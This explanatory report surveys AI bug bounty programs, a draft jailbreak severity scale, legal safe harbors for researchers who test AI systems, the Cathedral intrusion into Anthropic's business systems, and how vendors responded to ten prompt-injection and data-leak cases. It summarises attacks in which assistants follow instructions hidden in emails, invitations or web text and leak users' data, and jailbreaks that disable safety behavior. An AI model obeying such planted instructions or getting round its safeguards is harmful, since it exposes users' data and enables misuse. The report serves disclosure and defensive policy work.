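OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty program offered between $200 and $20,000 per flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). It attracted more than 4,500 hackers. Ellis of Bugcrowd, the platform that ran the program, told The Record that some were keen to learn but not yet finding anything critical (*ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*).

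OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. In a July 2024 version of the rules, the list of issues OpenAI would not pay for included jailbreaks, malicious code written by the model, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and anything that ran inside ChatGPT's own sandbox. Above the list, OpenAI told readers in capitals to stop and not skim, which suggests that many people had been sending such reports anyway. People could report model flaws on a separate form, normally without payment.

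OpenAI made an exception for model behavior with a "directly verifiable security impact" on a product in scope. In principle, this covered prompt injections that stole or altered a user's data, but researchers could not rely on the exception. When Rehberger reported in May 2024 that an attacker could write to ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue.

OpenAI's reasoning applies well to jailbreaks, because engineers can't remove a model's tendency to be persuaded, but less well to agent flaws. Rehberger's image leak began when a model followed instructions in a stranger's text, yet OpenAI largely stopped it with a discrete fix, checking image addresses. A vendor that rejects every report involving the model's behavior will reject some that its engineers could act on within days.

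### Private bounties for universal jailbreaks

In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each new universal jailbreak that produced detailed answers about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it raised the top reward to $25,000 and invited researchers to attack safety classifiers it had not yet released. A finding could therefore have changed the classifiers before any customer used them, although testing lasted only about a week. Anthropic (2025) said it limited the program to invited researchers so that it could give them timely feedback. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the 2024 program with its successors.

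Anthropic's ongoing program, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays up to $35,000. Accepted researchers receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a test version of the latest model with its classifiers. They look for a general technique that gets detailed answers to the questions, and Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers.

OpenAI has run similar programs since July 2025, when it invited biology and security specialists to attack ChatGPT agent (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). Its next campaign, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions, each in a fresh chat, without setting off moderation. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top prize for five questions. In July,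 OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000.

A fixed set of questions makes these reports easy to judge. The vendor runs the researcher's prompt with those questions and reads the answers to see whether the jailbreak is universal. But a serious jailbreak on any other subject earns no bounty.

OpenAI and Anthropic both require secrecy. OpenAI's 2025 and April 2026 terms put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers in Anthropic's program may say that it exists and that they take part, but they need permission to publish a jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may keep and publish whatever researchers submit.

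The restriction is partly justified, because the questions are sensitive and a jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on a competitor's model. But the published terms give no end date for it, so participants give up the deadline they would have under coordinated disclosure.

Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media, though it promised no reward when it opened that channel in May 2025. Researchers who dislike the vendors' terms can enter contests instead. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched one with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

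### Programs that pay for hijacked agents

Google pays for reports of many attacks whose eligibility was unclear under OpenAI's 2023 rules. Its AI program covers attacks that hijack an assistant to take harmful actions or leak a user's private data, as well as theft of a model's parameters. For example, it covers calendar invitations that make the recipient's assistant do something the recipient did not intend, much like the attacks on Gemini that Nassi, Cohen and Yair presented in 2025. Rewards go up to $20,000, depending mainly on the product and the type of harm.

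Google does not pay for jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes its reasons: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing all jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible." The first reason is sound if the bounty exists to protect users from attackers, but jailbreaks can harm people outside the conversation, such as the victims of a weapon that a jailbroken model helped someone build.

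Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems. It also changed its AI bounty rules more often than any other vendor that Piao and colleagues studied, mostly to adjust how it evaluates and pays for reports.

OpenAI opened a second public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, on March 25, 2026. It covers harmful behavior that does not qualify as a conventional security flaw, including third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or take a harmful action. Such an attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks remain out of scope, and OpenAI refers researchers to its private campaigns. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so its 2023 objection still applies to flaws outside the program's listed categories.

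SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with recommended fixes. The Effective Altruism Forum post counted only six rewarded reports in total, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post's most likely explanation was that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust, but Zenity's success in hijacking Atlas makes that less convincing. Low awareness of the program or strict judging could also explain the figures. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of accepted and rejected reports, which would settle the matter.

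### What 264 vendors accepted

Piao and colleagues also studied how common such programs were by collecting the reporting policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They tracked changes until August 2025, so the study does not cover OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty or Anthropic's program for Fable 5. They found no public way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%), not even a security email address. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how many companies explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI flaw.

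| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only 14 vendors took a position on prompt injection, so a researcher who finds one in another vendor's product usually has to guess whether that vendor wants a report. A vendor that takes no position may still fix such flaws. The code editor Cursor had patched prompt injections, although its policy did not mention AI.

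Vendors were more willing to accept flaws defined by their result than by their technique. Nine accepted unauthorized access to data and none excluded it, although prompt injection can provide such access. Researchers therefore have good reason to begin a report with what the attacker obtained, as Rehberger's two reports on ChatGPT's memory had also suggested.

OpenAI's argument that it could not patch AI flaws was also uncommon among the vendors that excluded them. Only one other vendor made it. Eight said that the flaws had no demonstrable impact, seven regarded them as expected model behavior, five said they could not reproduce them reliably, and four considered the risk low. Lack of impact, the most common objection, is a fair reason to reject a report that a chatbot can be made to swear, but not a report that an agent emailed a customer database to a stranger.

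### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 had shown that a vendor and a government could look at the same jailbreak and disagree completely about how serious it was. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic hoped that a shared standard would help developers sort new findings and describe the risk to governments consistently. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it uses four criteria:

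- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

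An assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the calculated level, for example because the vendor has no fix in prospect, but may not lower it.

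Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers greatly. Finding it today gives them nothing, because every scanner already detects it, so the jailbreak scores CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example from the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many kinds of attack. Anthropic rates this prompt CJS-4.

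Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is sensible, since attackers will use whatever is easiest. It also favors Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic says weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the finding would probably have been rated CJS-0 on this scale. Another weakness is that if every vendor adopts the method, one company's poorly protected model lowers the score of a jailbreak on everyone else's, even though the total danger has gone up.

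A public technique gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. That is a reasonable measure of immediate danger, but if vendors based payments on the CJS level, they would pay less for a jailbreak because its finder had behaved responsibly. Anthropic has not proposed linking payments to CJS levels.

The HackerOne program that opened alongside the scale accepts reports of potential cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which Anthropic's standing bounty does not cover. Quartz (2026) reported the program as part of the company's response to the June shutdown. Anthropic promised in its announcement to review submissions but did not mention a reward.

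### Two reports under each program's rules

Suppose a researcher has two findings. The first is an email that makes an assistant forward a private document to a stranger in 40% of attempts. The second is a jailbreak that gets a model to write attack code for one software flaw but fails on every other forbidden request. The table shows how each finding would fare if it affected the relevant vendor's product.

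| Program | Email hijack, 40% success | Narrow jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 security bounty | Eligible only if OpenAI accepts that it has a verifiable security impact | Excluded |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Below the 50% minimum, but possibly eligible as a high-impact exception | Excluded |
| OpenAI, private biology bounty | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Google, AI program | Eligible | Excluded |
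| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 program | Out of scope | Accepted for review |

Google is the best choice for the hijack. Its AI program covers the leak, and a 40% success rate might reduce the payment without ruling it out, because Google rates reports on probability as well as impact. Microsoft would probably treat the hijack as a vulnerability too, because it issued CVEs for EchoLeak and ShareLeak. Anthropic confirmed to Rehberger in 2025 that data exfiltration was in scope for its security team, so a researcher could report a hijack of Claude to that team.

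At OpenAI the result is harder to predict. Its announcement sets the 50% minimum, but the forum post quotes program rules that allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher can show the result was not a fluke. The announcement also does not specify a number of attempts. If each attempt is independent, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will succeed at least five times in ten about 37% of the time, so two researchers could test the same hijack honestly and reach opposite conclusions about whether it qualifies.

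The 50% minimum is also a poor guide to danger. An attacker who sends this email five times has about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6⁵), again assuming independent attempts. The forum post similarly argues that a flaw can do substantial damage even if it works only once. OpenAI needs some evidence that an attack is repeatable, but it could ask for the number of attempts and successes and consider the success rate alongside the harm.

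Anthropic's Fable 5 program is the only likely place to submit the narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak would score zero for breadth on the CJS scale because it works on a single vulnerability. If other public models would write the same code, it would also score zero for capability gain, and the assessment would end at CJS-0. If no other model could, the rating might be considerably higher, and Anthropic could raise it further if the vulnerability were in widely used software.

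### The case for a narrow scope

Vendors have practical reasons to limit what they accept, some of which have grown stronger since 2023. AI tools now let people with little expertise produce convincing bug reports in bulk. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that Google suspended a bounty for flaws in its open-source software in October 2026 because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. Google promised an update in early 2027 and kept its other bounties open. In July, GitHub had split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a similar influx of AI-generated reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

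Reports of flaws in models can take longer to check than reports of bugs in code. An engineer can often confirm a code bug by reading the relevant lines and running the attack once. To confirm a prompt injection that works 40% of the time, the engineer has to run it repeatedly and may get a different result after the next model update.

Duplicates are a bigger problem because a bounty normally pays the first person to report a flaw, which works if two reports of the same bug look alike. Attacks on a model may be worded differently but exploit the same weakness. The attack tool PISmith collected 7,132 working attacks on one small model, many of them variations on a few tricks. At $250 each, a vendor would owe almost $1.8 million for them and might learn only a few new things. Anthropic avoids this by paying only for a "novel" universal jailbreak, though it has to decide what counts as novel.

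OpenAI's original objection, that model flaws cannot be fixed individually, is weaker than these practical reasons. A report that does not lead to a patch can still supply a new kind of attack for training or show that an agent should lose access to a tool. OpenAI now pays for reports of prompt injections, which it has said it may never fully prevent.

Together, these arguments justify excluding rude answers, hallucinations and most narrow jailbreaks, but not a demonstrated theft of someone else's data, whatever part the model played in it. OpenAI accepts this last point in principle in its 2026 program. Restricting biology bounties to vetted people is also reasonable, but it leaves newcomers without a paid way to report a dangerous jailbreak. The forum post proposes a supervised test environment where they could prove their ability.

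### Pay, publication and fixes

OpenAI pays much more for ordinary bugs than for hijacked agents. It had already raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that in November 2026 the company raised many of its other security rewards and added bonuses that can bring the top payout to $172,000. A critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, four times the $7,500 maximum announced for the Safety Bug Bounty. Researchers who can find both kinds of flaw therefore have a financial reason to look for ordinary bugs. OpenAI also hired the security firm Cathedral that November to test its defenses from inside, an arrangement open only to chosen partners.

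This difference is not typical of the industry. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for traditional ones of equal severity, nine generally paid more and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe traditional flaw. Published ranges are a poor guide to what researchers actually receive, because the vendor decides how severe a report is and sometimes pays little even for a flaw it agrees is critical. Anthropic paid Guan $100 for one such flaw.

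The model bounties that pay the most also have the strictest confidentiality rules. A researcher can earn $50,000 from OpenAI or $35,000 from Anthropic for a universal jailbreak, but only by agreeing to confidentiality. OpenAI's public security program is more permissive, but researchers still need permission to publish. OpenAI aims to give it within 90 days of a report, but if it misses that target, researchers must still wait.

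Secrecy makes it difficult to judge whether bounties lead to safer models. In its 2024 security rules, OpenAI committed to fixing confirmed vulnerabilities "in a timely manner". For model flaws, which were reported through a separate form, it said only that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. In September 2026, OpenAI described retesting its safeguards against jailbreaks testers had already found. It reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credited the improvement to new training techniques, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it, if any, came from jailbreaks the company had paid for.

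No vendor has publicly linked a delayed or restricted model to a bounty report. Private programs, particularly Anthropic's 2025 test of unreleased classifiers, may have led to delays or restrictions, but their participants are not free to describe them. The Amazon finding that led to Fable 5's new classifier reached Anthropic directly, not through a bounty.

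## Legal protection for researchers who test AI systems, 2022–2026

A researcher who reports a flaw outside a bounty's scope usually isn't paid and may lose the legal protection that the bounty's rules provide. AI companies' terms of service ban jailbreaks and other attempts to bypass safeguards, mainly to deter misuse. The terms rarely include a clear exception for someone who plans to report the result.

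A researcher's risk depends on whose accounts and data the test reaches. When Rehberger tested ChatGPT, he attacked his own account and extracted his own data, so he risked little more than losing the account. If a researcher reaches a company's customer records, the company and its customers could sue, and federal prosecutors could bring charges. The table separates the main risks under US law.

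| Risk | Who can act | What the AI company can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a computer | Prosecutors, or the owner in a lawsuit | That it authorized the test and won't sue; prosecutors still make their own decision |
| Circumventing technology that protects copyrighted work | Companies in a lawsuit, or prosecutors if the act was willful and for profit | Not to sue |
| Breach of contract | The AI company | To waive the terms that the research breaks |
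| Account ban | The AI company | To leave the account open, or restore it |
| Claims by third parties | Owners of other systems the test reaches, and people whose data it exposes | Only to support the researcher |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, covers accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what the owner authorized. It is unclear whether a jailbreak qualifies, because the researcher has a valid account and only types text, but uses the account in a way the company has forbidden. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites this allegation as one sign of how a company might argue.

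### The Justice Department's good-faith policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". The person must also take care to avoid harm and use the findings primarily to promote security or safety.

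Legal protection for security research fits work on data theft, such as Aim Security's research on EchoLeak, better than it fits other AI research. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot treats job applicants differently by race is looking for bias, which can do harm without anyone breaking into a system. The same is true of a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A researcher can reasonably call a jailbreak a vulnerability because it defeats a safeguard. But OpenAI and other vendors have treated jailbreaks as safety issues and kept them out of their security programs. Prosecutors aren't bound by a vendor's classification, but it could make the policy harder for researchers to rely on.

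Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne had pressed the department to explain how the policy applied to AI, but had no further guidance in January 2026.

Federal charges over a bias study seem unlikely, because such a study usually harms nobody and uses only an ordinary account. The policy's other limits probably matter more. It guides federal prosecutors, but companies can still sue under the same law. It also doesn't protect researchers whose tests break laws unrelated to hacking. Longpre and colleagues note that deliberately getting a model to produce certain images is a crime in some places, even as a test.

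### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who bypass technology that controls access to copyrighted works, such as copy protection on a film. Software is also copyrighted, so a researcher who bypasses a technical control on an AI system could in theory break this law. The Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions every three years. Security researchers already had one, and a petition filed in 2023 requested another for research on bias in generative AI.

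The Hacking Policy Council (HPC), which represents security companies, supported the request together with a group of academics. HPC's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) summarizes the case they made to the office that August. They wanted the exemption to cover research on an AI system's trustworthiness in general, not just its security or safety. They conceded that terms of service are not a technological protection, since a written rule doesn't itself block access. But they argued that researchers also had to get around technical barriers, including the loss of access to an account.

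The Copyright Office turned down the request in October 2024, partly because it concluded that Section 1201 did not apply to common techniques for testing AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the decision still helped researchers, because they can cite the office's reasoning if a company threatens to sue them under Section 1201 for using one of those techniques. The center also warned that other techniques might break Section 1201 or other anti-hacking laws, and noted that both the Copyright Office and the Justice Department had acknowledged this gap in protection.

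The center convened the Hacking Policy Council, so it had a reason to present the decision as a partial success. But the loss was smaller than it looked, because an exemption would have removed liability only under Section 1201. Companies could still have sued researchers for breach of contract or banned their accounts.

### A proposal for two safe harbors

AI companies could remove some of these risks without waiting for Congress. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors, many of whom tested AI systems, asked developers to adopt a legal safe harbor and a technical one.

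Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who did good-faith research under its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under Section 1201 and waive any terms of service that prohibited the research. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

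The technical safe harbor addresses account bans, which a promise not to sue does not prevent. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. Both commitments would cover tests for any output that the company's usage policy prohibits, including hate speech and other problems outside traditional security.

Longpre and colleagues based the proposal partly on a review of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The safe harbors they found mostly covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorized account access. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared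 to have an appeals process. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a summary for policymakers, concluded that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection.

The team also knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney did so most often. The team withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. The one case it described involved Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who had studied whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. The company gave no refunds, so the cost could soon reach hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, making it difficult to open a new account. In its terms, Midjourney warned people who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come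 find You and collect that money from You."

This evidence shows that companies suspended researchers, but not how often. The paper relies on informal discussions with its authors' colleagues and acknowledges that these left out people whom the risk had deterred entirely. It also reports that OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules. It describes AI companies suspending researchers but no lawsuits against them.

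Even rare suspensions could discourage research, because someone who loses an account may have to stop other work that depends on it. Longpre and colleagues heard of researchers delaying studies, sharing results only with close contacts and choosing milder tests. Some might test only a model's text responses and avoid its use of tools, where prompt injection causes most of its harm.

### Could an attacker claim to be a researcher?

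Longpre and colleagues argued that criminals could not get safe harbor protection simply by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on what people did. Anyone seeking it would have to show afterwards, in court if necessary, that they had followed the rules. A criminal who stole data and never reported the flaw would not qualify, and companies could still pursue misuse.

This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor, because a court can examine someone's conduct after the fact. It is weaker for the technical safe harbor, because an automated system that detects a request for help with a weapon has to block it or let it through immediately, and a later finding of bad faith can't undo a dangerous response.

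"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" described telling good-faith researchers from malicious users as the main difficulty and proposed two ways to address it. Universities, nonprofits or a government research program could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys, with each organization responsible for any misuse of its keys. Companies that didn't want to share this decision could instead let suspended researchers appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. The first option offers better protection against dangerous answers, but it would probably exclude people without an institutional affiliation. Some of the most productive testers, including Rehberger, have published on their own blogs.

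In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this covered.

A year later, safe harbors were common only among companies whose disclosure policies mentioned AI. Piao and colleagues studied 264 vendors and found safe harbors in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. The companies that mentioned AI probably have more experienced security teams, so mentioning it may not itself lead them to offer protection. The figures also do not show whether those safe harbors covered bias or jailbreaks.

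### HackerOne's standard wording

HackerOne tried to make such promises easier to adopt by writing one that any of its customers could use. When it announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026, it said that legal ambiguity was slowing responsible testing (HackerOne, 2026). The framework drew on the academic campaign, and HackerOne listed *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) among its influences. That policy paper, published in June 2024, argued that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws.

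A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized. It agrees not to sue or report the researcher, to grant a limited exemption from its terms of service and usage policies, and to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized work. The statement covers safety bypasses and unintended output, which an ordinary security safe harbor may not.

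HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance addresses Longpre's complaint about companies that decide for themselves whether a researcher acted in good faith. It recommends that the company and the researcher try to agree and, if they can't, look to established best practice. A company should not withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement, though clear evidence of bad faith means the protection never applied.

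HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research is off until a company opts in, whereas its older Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers traditional security research, is on by default for new programs. Companies that adopt the AI safe harbor receive a badge on their program page. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement. It mentioned Anthropic as a customer, but a customer can run a bounty on the platform without adopting the AI safe harbor.

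Even a willing company can make promises only about AI systems it owns or controls. A bank that builds a chatbot on Anthropic's Claude, for example, could authorize tests of the chatbot but couldn't waive Anthropic's terms for the underlying model. It also couldn't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or a customer from suing after a researcher read that customer's records. The announcement doesn't mention an appeals process for suspended accounts, so it offers less than the technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

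### OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms

OpenAI has been more willing than Anthropic to extend its general safe harbor to research on model behavior. Its 2024 change to the safe harbor covered academics who study model safety, but hobbyists and journalists would have had less reason to feel protected. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI opened in 2026 also helps researchers, because a company that pays for a type of report will find it harder to argue that the testing behind it was unauthorized, at least if the researcher followed the program's rules.

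Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quoted it in January 2026, defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. Researchers may do only what is necessary to prove the flaw exists and must not exfiltrate or delete data. These limits are reasonable for an attack on a company's computers but awkward for a study that measures how often a model gives harmful advice, because such a study needs many answers and may not reveal a specific vulnerability. Anthropic handles universal jailbreaks through bounties with separate terms.

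Both companies also want some control over publication. OpenAI requires researchers in its public security program to get permission before publishing. Anthropic tells researchers not to disclose a flaw without notice from the company, but adds that it fully supports their right to publish and wants "only to coordinate on the timing". A researcher who gets no answer from Anthropic still has to decide whether publishing would forfeit the safe harbor. This is a practical concern because Guan and Rehberger each disagreed with Anthropic over how it handled a report.

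OpenAI also commissions work from a network of testers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year. They have clear permission to test, but OpenAI decides who takes part and what they examine.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral tested these protections in practice. Four former staffers of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's short-lived federal cost-cutting agency, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a draft report by Cathedral that the Washington Post had reviewed.

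According to Cathedral, its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents could reach meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages, including discussions of advanced models. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

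Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic said that Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights (the learned parameters that make up a model) or customers' conversations with Claude. A spokesperson said that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day, according to a statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

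Cathedral carried out the test under Anthropic's program for outside researchers, but the two companies disagreed about whether it had followed the rules. Anthropic accused Cathedral of failing to disclose everything it had done and of exaggerating the national security implications. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral responded that it had limited its data access to the "absolute minimum", in line with best practices for security research.

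The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, who had organized the June open letter on Fable 5, to review the draft. He concluded that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. His view supports the finding's importance but doesn't establish whether Cathedral followed the rules, which outsiders could judge only with Anthropic's logs and Cathedral's own records.

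Anthropic's charge of exaggeration has little bearing on legal protection, because a safe harbor depends on how researchers behave during a test, and a researcher can follow every rule and still overstate what the results mean. Incomplete disclosure is a more serious charge, because a company can't investigate or repair what it doesn't know about.

Cathedral used AI agents to find flaws in ordinary software, so the gaps in protection for AI research made little difference here. The Justice Department's policy plainly covers tests for this kind of flaw. A prosecutor would ask whether Cathedral took enough care to avoid harm and whether it tested solely in good faith. Cathedral would need to explain why its agents had to access sensitive data such as salary details and private messages to prove the flaw. The publicity may have helped Cathedral sell its services, but the same is true of most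 security firms that publish research.

Neither company has published enough technical detail to show whether the agents circumvented any technology covered by Section 1201. Even if they did, the Copyright Office's 2024 decision on AI research would not have helped much, because Cathedral's targets were not AI models.

Protection from a lawsuit by Anthropic would depend on the program's terms. If Anthropic still reserved the sole right to judge good faith, as it did in 2024, Cathedral could lose the safe harbor on Anthropic's accusation alone. Under HackerOne's Gold Standard, the two companies would have to compare Cathedral's conduct with accepted practice, and Cathedral might keep its protection even if it had broken a reporting rule by mistake. Anthropic could still have banned Cathedral's accounts under its ordinary terms. Cutting off access to the internal systems was different from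 a ban, since any company would do that to stop an intrusion.

The software vendors posed the largest remaining risk. Anthropic could authorize Cathedral to test Anthropic's systems, but not the vendors' computers. Cathedral notified the vendors and withheld their names, which made a hostile response less likely but was not prior permission. Under HackerOne's standard terms, Anthropic would have had to support Cathedral against a vendor's claim only if the research was authorized, and Anthropic disputed whether Cathedral had followed the rules.

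Anthropic also had an interest in clear rules, because the intrusion exposed other people's information. Some privacy laws require companies to report data breaches, and according to HackerOne's guidance, a clear statement of authorization may help distinguish legitimate research from a reportable breach. Anthropic told federal officials about the intrusion and turned off the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it. None of the press accounts links the episode to a change in Claude.

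Those accounts mention no lawsuit or criminal charge against Cathedral. That is weak evidence that the protections worked, because Cathedral had raised $160 million and, according to a senior administration official, held cybersecurity contracts with three federal agencies. A student who had done the same thing would have had far less money for lawyers and fewer government contacts. When OpenAI hired Cathedral the following month, the two companies could agree on the limits beforehand.

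## Why vendors respond as they do

The ten cases below date from 2023 to 2026 and include every kind of response on the scale. "Fixable in code" means that ordinary programming could block the route the researcher used, even if the model would still wrongly treat a stranger's text as a request.

| Case | Who showed the flaw | First report | Before or after launch | Fixable in code? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
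| Image leak in Bing Chat, 2023 | Rehberger | Private | After | Yes | Blocked the path within 68 days |
| Image leak in ChatGPT, 2023 | Samoilenko and Rehberger | Public and private | After | Yes | No action, then partly blocked the path after 255 days |
| Recall, 2024 | Beaumont and Hagenah | Public | Before | Yes | Delayed the launch |
| Slack AI, 2024 | PromptArmor | Private | After | Probably | No action, then a patch on the day of publication |
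| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Aim Security | Private | After | Yes | Blocked the path in about five months |
| Claude Code Security Review, 2025 | Guan | Private | After | Yes | Blocked one command and added a warning |
| Local files in Comet, 2025–2026 | Zenity | Private | After | Yes | Restricted a feature |
| PipeLeak in Agentforce, 2026 | Capsule Security | Private | After | Yes | Reportedly restricted a feature after press coverage |
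| Atlas, 2026 | Zenity | Private | After | No | No patch |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Amazon | Private, then to officials | After | No | Withdrew the model under a government order, then blocked the path |

Vendors usually closed an attack route when ordinary code could close it. They did so, at least in part, in all eight cases marked "yes" or "probably" in the table. There are exceptions outside the table. For example, Manifold found that Claude for Chrome still lacked a check after eight releases. Vendors also differed in speed, with OpenAI taking almost four times as long as Microsoft to act on the same image weakness.

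Vendors often made changes soon after a flaw was publicized, but not always. Slack and Salesforce acted on the day their flaws were reported in the news, whereas OpenAI left the image leak unfixed through two rounds of public posts. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and Perplexity fixed the file-access flaw in Comet before the researchers published, although both companies could expect publication eventually.

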